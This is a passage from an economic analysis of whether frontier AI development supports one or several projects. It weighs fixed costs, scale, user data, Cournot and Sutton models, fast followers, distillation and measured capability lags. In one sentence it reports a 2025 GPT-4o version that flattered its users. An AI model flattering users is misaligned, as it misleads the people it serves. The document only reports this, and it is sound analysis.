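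The case for a single project rests on four premises: developing a model has a high fixed cost, each answer is cheap to produce, one model can serve many purposes, and user data makes a popular model better.

### High fixed costs

Vipra and Korinek count computing power for training, datasets, skilled staff and other items such as energy as fixed costs. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million and thought that computing costs at that level would not deter newcomers for long. They expected larger models to create the serious barrier, and they were right at least that costs would grow.

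Goldstein and Salib accept that the sums are large but compare them with the size of the market. They add a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 to perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, and compare the total with the more than $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. They conclude that a market in which $6 billion of costs brings in over $10 billion of revenue does not have exclusionary fixed costs.

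The comparison is the right one, but $1 billion is far too low for the fixed cost because final training runs are only a small part of R&D compute. OpenAI was on course to spend roughly $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. With that figure, its costs come to $14 billion, excluding most salaries, and there is no surplus.

Goldstein and Salib anticipate part of this objection. In a footnote, they say that frontier companies probably lose money because they invest so heavily in research and growth, not because their earlier investments failed to pay off. Each model may indeed pay off when considered separately. But a developer that stopped investing in the next model would soon fall behind the frontier, so the research is part of the fixed cost of being a frontier developer.

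*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project has a reason to enter, because half the revenue would still pay for its training. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people at most tasks.) Forethought accepts that a single project might still be more efficient. But it argues that markets aren't always maximally efficient, that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost, and that antitrust law pushes against monopolies. If so, rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

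The rule takes revenue as given and divides it, but a second seller usually forces prices down. A simple model can show how much difference this makes, but there are three more premises to deal with first.

### Low cost per answer

Narechania argues that answering a query costs little once a model is trained, so the average cost per query keeps falling as the number of queries grows. A firm with more customers can then charge less than a smaller rival and still cover its costs.

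Goldstein and Salib reply with the example of a ping-pong ball factory, which has high fixed costs and low costs per ball. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another one more cheaply than the first firm could. High fixed costs and low running costs therefore aren't enough to create a natural monopoly.

This is correct about factories but doesn't help much with AI. The owner of a trained model can copy its parameters onto as many chips as it can get, so the model itself doesn't limit capacity. When OpenAI runs out of capacity, it needs more chips but not another training run, while a new competitor needs chips and a trained model.

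The shortage of chips raises their price for everyone. Two firms with a million chips each push up chip prices about as much as one firm with two million, so splitting the customers between them would save little. Two smaller firms might serve the market more cheaply if one firm's costs per answer rose steeply as it grew.

A better reply is that the total cost of answers is no longer so low. Vipra and Korinek noted that the cost of a single answer is not very informative by itself, because a business may need millions of answers a day, and the relevant figure is how many it takes to replace a worker. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, use far more tokens per task,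 so customers' bills need not fall.

The outline of the RAND study classes inference as a variable cost that is less significant than training. But Anthropic spent about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on inference in 2025, and a larger developer can't spread that cost over more customers.

Even so, the remaining economies of scale were large. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $7 billion on everything else. If all of the $7 billion were fixed, serving twice as many customers would have cut the average cost per customer by 36%, and serving ten times as many would have cut it by 65%. The true savings would be smaller, because some of those costs, such as sales staff, grow with the number of customers. But a firm with a tenth of the leader's customers and the same research budget would still be at a serious disadvantage, which must be true for the premise to hold.

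### One model for many purposes

Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Vipra and Korinek expect these to be very large in AI because the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code. Adapting a model to a particular customer costs much less than training it, and the customer often supplies the necessary data, such as a healthcare provider's treatment records. So a firm that has paid for one general model could enter many markets at little extra cost.

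Goldstein and Salib answer that the products differ. Some users prefer the way Claude talks, ChatGPT may solve a mathematical problem that Claude can't, and Claude may write better code. A company may want to pay for both even if one is better or cheaper on average. Narechania accepts the general point and gives the example of two song-recommendation services, one that looks for similar genres and one that looks for similar lyrics.

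Differences between products protect a rival only if the leader can't supply both versions itself. Anthropic already sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, and nothing obvious stops a developer from offering several personalities. Differences in ability are harder to copy. GPT-6.2 Astra's weakness at software engineering suggests that even a leading developer with billions to spend does not lead at everything.

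Some buyers also have a reason to keep a second supplier. Vipra and Korinek warn that a model's owner can cut off a customer at will, which could ruin a business built on that model. A business worried about this might accept a slightly worse second model as insurance. This probably makes it easier for a second and a third seller to find customers than economies of scope alone would suggest, though it would do little to help a tenth.

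### Data from users

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Facebook is the usual example. AI users mostly don't talk to one another through the model, so the proposed effect is indirect: more users produce more data, developers use the data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Narechania argues that the first product in a market gets recent and relevant data from customers before any competitor does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise lists training on user data among the self-reinforcing advantages of market leaders.

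Vipra and Korinek themselves put little weight on this. They call network effects in AI "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data "is, to a first approximation, irrelevant," because developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which requires hard problems, reliable ways to check the answers and good training environments. They also think that additional user data brings diminishing returns and can even do harm. Their example of harm is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users in April 2025, which they blame on too much training on user preferences.

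*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach the opposite conclusion. In the model, the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly data feeds back into quality to how quickly a data advantage decays. Several firms can coexist until this ratio passes a threshold, beyond which the industry tends towards a natural monopoly. The paper puts early AI, trained on fixed public datasets, below the threshold and argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data moves the industry above it.

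The threshold follows from the model's assumptions, but the paper's argument about where the industry stands combines two different kinds of data, human feedback and synthetic data. Human feedback can come from customers, although developers can also pay people to provide it. Developers generate synthetic data with their own models and chips, so a project with no customers can produce as much as its computing budget allows. A growing role for synthetic data therefore doesn't by itself favour the project with the most users.

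Reinforcement learning weakens the user-data loop but also raises fixed costs. Vipra and Korinek foresaw this in 2023, noting that synthetic data and simulated environments reduce the need to collect data and increase the need for computing power. A newcomer can now get good training data without winning 900 million users, but it has to pay for environments and the compute to use them, which cost a small firm as much as a large one.

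User data could also become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. Office agents might learn in a similar way, since customers accept some work and send the rest back, which gives the developer a record of real tasks with a rough grade attached. That would favour the developer with the most customers. There is little evidence of this so far, and the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* notes that earlier fears about data have not come true.

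The user-data loop is the weakest of the four premises. High fixed costs and economies of scale are real, but it is uncertain how many firms can afford those costs.

### How many firms the sales can support

A standard model of competition can test Forethought's rule. Suppose buyers spend S on AI each year, whatever the price, and n firms sell the same product. Each firm pays a fixed cost F and a cost of c per unit. Each decides how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, and the price adjusts until all of it is sold. The French economist Augustin Cournot described this form of competition in 1838.

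If the firms sell Q units in total, the price is P = S/Q. A firm that sells q units earns a little more by selling one extra unit, but the extra unit also lowers the price of all its other units. It stops expanding when the net gain in revenue equals the unit cost:

S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

Because the firms are equal, q = Q/n, and the condition becomes P(1 − 1/n) = c. Each firm therefore keeps 1/n of its revenue after paying unit costs. Its revenue is S/n, so it has S/n² left to pay for F.

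| Number of firms | Price, as a multiple of unit cost | Revenue per firm | Left to pay for F | Total spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | S/2 | S/4 | 4F |
| 3 | 1.50 | S/3 | S/9 | 9F |
| 4 | 1.33 | S/4 | S/16 | 16F |
| 5 | 1.25 | S/5 | S/25 | 25F |

Firms keep entering as long as S/n² is at least F, so entry stops near n = √(S/F). If buyers spend 100 and the fixed cost is 40, spending is 2.5 times the fixed cost, so a second project should enter under Forethought's rule. In the model, however, two firms would each have only 25 left to pay a fixed cost of 40, so the second stays out. If buyers spend 400 and the fixed cost is 20, four firms enter and each has 25 left to pay it. A fifth firm would reduce that to 16, below the fixed cost.

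A second firm can enter only if total spending exceeds four times the fixed cost. The threshold in Forethought's rule is half what it should be because the rule omits the cost of serving customers, which takes half of all revenue when two firms compete in this way.

The four-firm example also shows that the number of firms that minimises costs can differ from the number the market supports. Four firms spend 80 on fixed costs, whereas a single firm would spend 20, so costs are subadditive and a planner could save 60 by using one firm. The market still supports four because buyers spend enough to cover the duplicated fixed costs.

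The assumption of Cournot competition is open to dispute. If the products were identical and the firms competed on price, each would undercut the other until the price reached the unit cost. Neither would recover its fixed cost, as Goldstein and Salib say of two rival ping-pong factories, so a second firm that foresaw this would never enter. If the products differ enough for both firms to keep prices high, Forethought's rule is more accurate, provided that "revenue" means revenue after inference costs. Real AI developers are probably somewhere between these two cases, because their products are similar but not identical and they have limited numbers of chips.

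Most of the benefit to buyers comes from the first few competitors. The price falls from twice the unit cost with two firms to 1.33 times with four and 1.04 times with 25. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) applies a Cournot model to AI and finds a similar pattern, with most of the change coming between monopoly and a small oligopoly.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $17.6 billion. If staying at the frontier cost about $9 billion, which OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute, revenue was about twice the fixed cost and the model gives room for 1.4 firms. If it cost about $4.1 billion, which Anthropic spent on R&D compute, the model gives room for 2.1. These rough estimates leave out the AI revenue of Google and other companies, which would raise the number of firms, and researchers' pay, which would lower it.

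Yet at least three companies were at or near the frontier that year. Investors and parent companies paid the difference, presumably because they expected sales to grow much faster than fixed costs. The model would give four firms if fixed costs had stayed at $9 billion while the market grew to $144 billion a year, but fixed costs have not stayed at that level.

### When firms compete by spending more

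In the Cournot model, F is given, like the price of a machine that every firm has to buy. But AI developers choose how much to spend on research, and they spend more when they expect a better model to win customers. Economists call this an endogenous sunk cost, and John Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) is the classic account of its effects. Sutton's central idea is that a larger market may lead existing firms to spend more on quality instead of making room for additional firms.

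A simple version of the theory adds only product quality to the Cournot model. Let u be the quality of a firm's product, measured so that buyers will pay twice as much for twice the quality. The fixed cost rises in proportion to u to the power g, so doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by 4 if g is 2 and by 16 if g is 4. The number of firms then follows in six steps.

1. Buyers compare quality per dollar, so better quality works like a lower unit cost. A firm with quality u has an effective unit cost of k = c/u.

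2. In Cournot competition, a firm with market share s keeps a share s of its revenue after unit costs. Its revenue is sS, so it earns Ss² before paying F. With n equal firms, s is 1/n and this is S/n², as before.

3. The condition behind step 2 is P(1 − s) = k for every firm, where P is now the price per unit of quality. Adding it up over all n firms gives P(n − 1) = K, where K is the sum of all the firms' effective unit costs. One firm's share is therefore s = 1 − (n − 1)k/K.

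4. Starting from equality, suppose that one firm improves its quality by 1%. Its k falls by 1% and K falls by 1/n of 1%, so its market share rises by 0.01 × (n − 1)²/n². Its earnings, Ss², rise by 0.01 × 2S(n − 1)²/n³.

5. The same improvement raises its fixed cost by g%, or 0.01 × gF. Firms keep improving until the gain equals the cost, which gives 2S(n − 1)²/n³ = gF.

6. New firms enter until nothing is left over, which means F = S/n². Substituting this into step 5 gives 2(n − 1)²/n = g, or

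n + 1/n − 2 = g/2

The number of firms depends on how expensive quality is but not on the size of the market, S, which has dropped out of the equation.

| g | Cost of doubling quality | n | Whole firms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.7 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 times | 4.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 6.9 | 6 |

A result of 2.6 firms means that two firms make a profit, but all three would lose money if a third entered. For example, with g = 2 and a market of 100, two firms each have 25 left after unit costs, spend 12.5 of it on quality and keep the rest. With three firms, each would have only 11.1 left but would have to spend 14.8 on quality to keep up.

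If the market grew to 400 and the fixed cost stayed at 12.5, there would be room for five firms. But with four times as much revenue at stake, the two existing firms would each raise their spending on quality to 50. With three firms, each would face a fixed cost of 59 and have 44 to pay it with, so the third would still stay out.

The model points to a few firms because the incentive to spend changes with their number. A lone seller has no rivals to take customers from, so it spends little on quality, which leaves room for a second firm. As more firms enter, each earns less but has more customers to win from the others, so it spends a growing share of its income on quality. With g = 2, two firms would each spend half of what they have left on quality, while three would each have to spend a third more than they have left.

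Recent figures are compatible with this, since Anthropic's spending on compute has grown along with its revenue. But they don't confirm Sutton's theory, because spending would also have risen with revenue if developers had simply spent whatever they could raise. In a summary of the two economists' later work, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* quotes their view that the number of players a market of a given size can support "is shrinking fast", and adds that market growth offsets this. In Sutton's theory the two effects cancel out, at least once the market is large.

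The market looks far less concentrated when all developers are counted. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a concentration index of about 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal firms. The same index by country was 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. But the underlying sample includes 164 models from 2025 alone, so most of them can't have been close to the best in the world. In Sutton's theory, only a limited number of firms compete for the highest quality, but many others can sell something cheaper to buyers who don't need the best. Vipra and Korinek likewise expect intense competition behind the frontier.

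The hard part is estimating g. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If "several" means two, g is about 6.6 and the market has room for five firms. If it means three, g is about 10 and there is room for six. But these figures are based on test performance, whereas quality in the economic model means what buyers will pay. An agent that finishes a job may be worth far more to them than one that gets 90% of the way. If twice the performance is worth four times as much to buyers, the 6.6 estimate falls to 3.3 and there is room for only three firms.

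The equation gives fewer than two firms if g is below 1, which happens when the value of a model to its buyers grows faster than the cost of developing it. If superintelligence is worth a thousand times as much as today's best model and costs a hundred times as much to develop, the market should support only one seller. It should support several if the next tenfold increase in spending brings a modest improvement.

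The equation also assumes that all fixed costs are spending on quality. A fixed cost that every firm must pay just to take part, such as the cost of meeting safety regulations, reduces the number of firms in a small market but has less effect as the market grows.

### What the models leave out

Both models assume that every firm gets the same quality for its money, which can fail if the leader keeps a better method secret. If that method gives its model twice the quality for the same spending, two firms no longer split the market equally. In a market of 100, the leader has 44 left to pay its fixed cost and the rival has 11, instead of 25 each. Vipra and Korinek observed that secrecy was growing in 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design and Google did the same for PaLM 2.

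Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that secrecy or patents will keep new firms out for long. They still expect concentration, because established companies control things a newcomer needs, including computing capacity, private data and the means to serve a model to millions of users. They forecast that newcomers will mostly build applications on the models of a few large companies, though they think a single large company could prevent even this oligopoly by sharing its models openly. Learning from the leader also lowers followers' fixed costs, which makes room for more firms than either model allows.

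Subsidies can also change the number of projects. In the earlier example with S = 100 and F = 40, each of two firms lost 15 a year. If a government or a rich parent company covers one firm's loss, that firm can stay indefinitely. The other, equally good firm keeps losing 15 a year until it finds its own backer or leaves. So a subsidy may produce two projects where sales would support one, or it may only decide which one survives. Google and Meta can pay such a subsidy out of their advertising income.

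Finally, the models include only revenue from sales, and some projects' backers may care more about other rewards. A state may want military power, and a founder may want to shape how superintelligence turns out. Investors may be paying for a small chance of an enormous business, since Vipra and Korinek think developers could, at the extreme, compete for the entire economy.

Suppose that the prize is worth another 100 and that every project has an equal chance of winning it. With three projects, each can expect 11 from sales and 33 from the prize, which is enough to cover a fixed cost of 40. With four, each could expect only 31, so the market can support three projects, whereas sales alone would support only one. But the chances may be far from equal. If the leader is much more likely to win, a second project in this example will enter only if it believes its own chance is at least 15%.

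## How cheaply a late project can catch up

A late project can spend much less than the first one did, because the cost of reaching any given level of quality falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib base much of their case against a natural monopoly on these fast followers. They argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, and that this will probably stay true indefinitely.

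### What gets cheaper with time

Matching an old model gets cheaper over time because both algorithms and chips improve. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. The uncertainty is wide, from about five months to 14. Better chips make a unit of compute about 28% cheaper each year at the historical rate.

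| Delay | Compute needed | Price of compute | Cost of matching the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% | 85% | 51% |
| 12 months | 35% | 72% | 26% |
| 24 months | 13% | 52% | 7% |

General progress therefore saves a project six months behind the leader only about half the cost (37% to 63%). For a tenfold saving, it would have to be about 20 months behind. If following at six months is cheap, something besides general progress must also be lowering followers' costs.

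Newer evidence suggests that they are. Chow estimates that better methods brought a tenfold gain in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which implies a halving time of about seven months, close to the older figure. But some followers did far better in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, which includes training-compute estimates alongside index scores.

| Earlier model | Later model | Index scores | Delay | Reduction in training compute |
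|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 126, then 133 | 21 months | 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 142, then 142 | 3 months | 8 times |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 150, then 148 | 6 months | 11 times |

The first pair fits an eight-month halving time almost exactly, although DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. For the other two pairs to fit, the compute needed would have to halve every month or two. General progress can't be that fast, since a year of monthly halvings would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 4,000. The compute estimates are rough (Epoch AI marks GPT-5's as speculative), and these are favourable examples with closely matched scores. Still, only a very large error in the estimates could explain the whole difference.

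### Copying methods and copying answers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a project with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by using its compute more efficiently. A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leaders, because if both become twice as efficient, the leaders still have ten times the effective compute.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't pass this test. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), bring larger savings in larger training runs. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those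 at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Copying the leaders' methods is more promising. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Knowing that something works saves a competitor many failed experiments. Researchers who change employers take more detailed knowledge with them, but they move to the leaders as well as away from them, and the leaders can read everything that open developers publish. Even though they can copy, Z.ai and MiniMax still need to do research, and they spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

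Followers can also copy a model's answers. In what the industry loosely calls distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way, using answers from its reasoning model R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

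Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for distillation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so distilling that much text into the 14-billion-parameter Qwen takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ to train the original Qwen, nearly 5,000 times as many. Distillation is therefore a last step that takes little compute, but somebody has to pay for a good model to start from.

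According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens. Those tokens could help a great deal, although training on another model's answers doesn't replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

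A rough calculation supports this. On Chow's figures, more physical compute and better methods together raised effective compute tenfold a year, so a project with a tenth of the leader's physical compute and equally good methods should be a year behind. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was about 25 times Z.ai's, which should put Z.ai 17 months behind. The actual lag in June 2026 was seven months, which is what we would expect if Z.ai had six or seven times the compute it paid for.

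### Large compute gaps and small score gaps

Goldstein and Salib have a second argument, which would hold even if training costs stopped falling. Model performance follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute than the last. In the 2020 study they cite, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, the relationship is approximately

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Turned around, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only 12% higher.

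The argument is weakest where it infers usefulness from loss. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job 13% of the time, and one that gets 98% right finishes it less than 2% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 8 points behind the leading model on Epoch AI's index. At the rough rate of 5 points per doubling of task length, they could complete tasks only about a third as long as the leading model could.

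A follower's model can still be good enough for a particular purpose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Someone planning such an attack wouldn't need the best model, but a project trying to automate AI research might, if the research depends on long tasks that only the leader's model can finish.

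### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

The best-known evidence that a late project can catch up cheaply is a single cost estimate in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report multiplies the hours that DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
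| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to the published design and arrived at about 2.5 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek's figure can be explained without a secret breakthrough.

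The costs left out of the total matter more. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The final pre-training run never had to go back to an earlier saved version, so the failures the total leaves out are those in the earlier experiments. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training presumably don't include making that model.

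Even the post-training figure seems to cover only one successful attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that choosing the learning rate for one stage of a much smaller open model's post-training involved testing four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training. The same paper puts the cost of training Olmo 3 at $2.75 million but describes elapsed time as a more representative measure.

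If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is a guess, because DeepSeek hasn't published its budget, but it suggests that the headline figure could be far below the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

Goldstein and Salib give two answers to the objection that DeepSeek's training cost leaves out research. First, OpenAI's published training costs leave it out too, so adding it only to DeepSeek's would be unfair. Second, now that DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can train a V3-level model for around $5 million.

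The first answer's comparison is right. At rental prices, GPT-4's final run cost about $80 million, some 14 times as much as V3's, and V3 was better. The 21 months between them account for most of that saving. The second answer is right about V3, except that DeepSeek didn't publish the data. But to stay close to the frontier, a project has to match a model whose methods are still partly secret, then do so again a few months later. V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, and the leaders had passed 165 by the autumn of 2026. A newcomer who spent $5 million following V3's recipe today would be more than two years behind.

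### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the current lag range from under two months to nearly a year, mostly because they measure different things. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) analysed Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July. Epoch AI has also published several estimates.

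| Source | Followers | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General capability | 7 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
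| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points also corresponds to about seven months.

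Even six or seven months may understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

AISI tested models on 70 short security problems, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, reaching about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers have narrowed the gap on these tests. But GLM-5.2 did not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI's American counterpart,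 CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Each lag in the table is the age of the leading model that a follower can match today, not the time the follower will need to match today's leader. scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. The backward-looking lag on Epoch AI's index was about five months, but on current trends Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match it. A trend line for Chinese developers as a group gave 11 months. These forecasts assume that trends continue and use a converted score for Mythos Preview, so the exact dates are not very reliable. But the two measures do differ, and the gap between them is largest just after the leader has made a jump.

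Open models may be closing the commercial gap faster than they are reducing their lag in months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

### The case that the leaders' advantage is eroding

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and argues that large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, gives no lasting advantage. Developers take most of that text from the public internet, DeepSeek's cost-saving methods are also public, and each new generation of models costs far more but improves less on the one before. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, from letting models reason longer over each answer, and from connecting them to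 search engines and other tools. Grogan's strongest example is GPT-5, which needed less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 but performed better.

Two pieces of Grogan's evidence are weaker than they look. Grogan cites the rise in scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from about 70% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, and GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. Grogan also says R1 cost under $6 million to train, a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for frontier models. The $6 million figure is roughly right if it includes V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, since DeepSeek put R1's own training at $294,000. However, the projection was for the most expensive runs of 2025 and 2026, and R1 didn't match the best models of those years. R1's cost was closer to 1/85 of the estimated $500 million for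 GPT-4.5.

The claim about pre-training may still be correct. If so, a project would no longer need the largest pre-training run, which helps newcomers, but it may still need the most compute. OpenAI's research compute was on course to nearly double in the year it released GPT-5, because post-training and experiments also use chips. Letting a model reason for longer shifts even more of the cost to inference.

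### Whether close followers become separate superintelligence projects

A project that is six months behind can still reach superintelligence six months after the leader. What the first project could do in the meantime depends on how fast AI research goes once AI systems carry it out. If the lags above persisted and nothing else changed, several projects would reach superintelligence within about a year of the first. But those lags come from a period when leaders sold access to most of their best models and following them was profitable, and either condition could end.

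A follower that relies on distillation needs access to the leader's model. Epoch AI warns that leaders could reserve their strongest systems for themselves or for selected customers. scaling01 thinks this was already happening in the summer of 2026, which would mean that Kimi K3 had caught up less than it appears to have. Withholding a model costs the leader revenue, which matters to a company that depends on sales, but a project close to superintelligence might value a few months of secrecy more. Its followers would then lose their best source of training data. They could continue with their own research, but a project like Z.ai would lose some of the six- or sevenfold advantage that has kept it close.

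When followers can catch up cheaply, companies can also have less reason to lead. Goldstein and Salib expect any period of monopoly profits to be short. Suppose a new model costs $20 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month more than the next-best one until followers match it. The leader makes a profit of $4 billion if that takes a year, but loses $8 billion if it takes six months. After such a loss, private investors may stop paying for the next advance. The number of leading companies could then fall even as the number just behind them grows.

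Releasing open weights also complicates the count. If Moonshot published a superintelligent model, thousands of organisations could run it even though only one project had trained it. Developers may not keep publishing their weights. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has retreated from that position, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was doing the same.

Finally, a project needs chips to run the model it has trained. A follower with a model as good as the leader's but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies, if each copy used the same compute. Followers' models are often cheaper to run, though. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If those prices reflect the compute used, which is doubtful, a project with a tenth of the leader's chips could run almost a fifth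 as many copies of GLM-5.2 as the leader could of Opus 4.6. It could run seven times as many copies of V4-Pro as the leader could of Opus 4.6, but V4-Pro got less far in the attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier.

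## Who has entered and who has dropped out

Getting close to the frontier has proved easier than staying there. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released Grok-2. By November 2024 that model ranked third on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI kept spending and built two of the world's largest data centres, but in June 2026 its best model was 11 months behind the leader's.

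### Entrants and exits since 2017

Google had the first chance to build on the transformer, which its researchers published in 2017, but OpenAI used the design for a series of ever larger language models, starting with GPT-1 in 2018. Their success surprised both of Google's AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google later merged.

The table lists the main developers that have tried since then. Lags are measured on Epoch AI's index as of June 2026 unless the entry gives another date.

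| Developer | Start | Who paid | How near the frontier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Transformer, 2017 | Its advertising business | First in March 2025; within about two months of the top in October 2026 | Responded late to ChatGPT, then caught up |
| OpenAI | Founded 2015, GPT-1 in 2018 | Donors, then Microsoft and others | First | Still at the frontier |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Amazon, Google, venture investors | First in early 2024; under 1 month | Still at the frontier |
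| Meta | First Llama model, 2023 | Its advertising business | 6 months | Fell behind, returned with Muse Spark in April 2026 |
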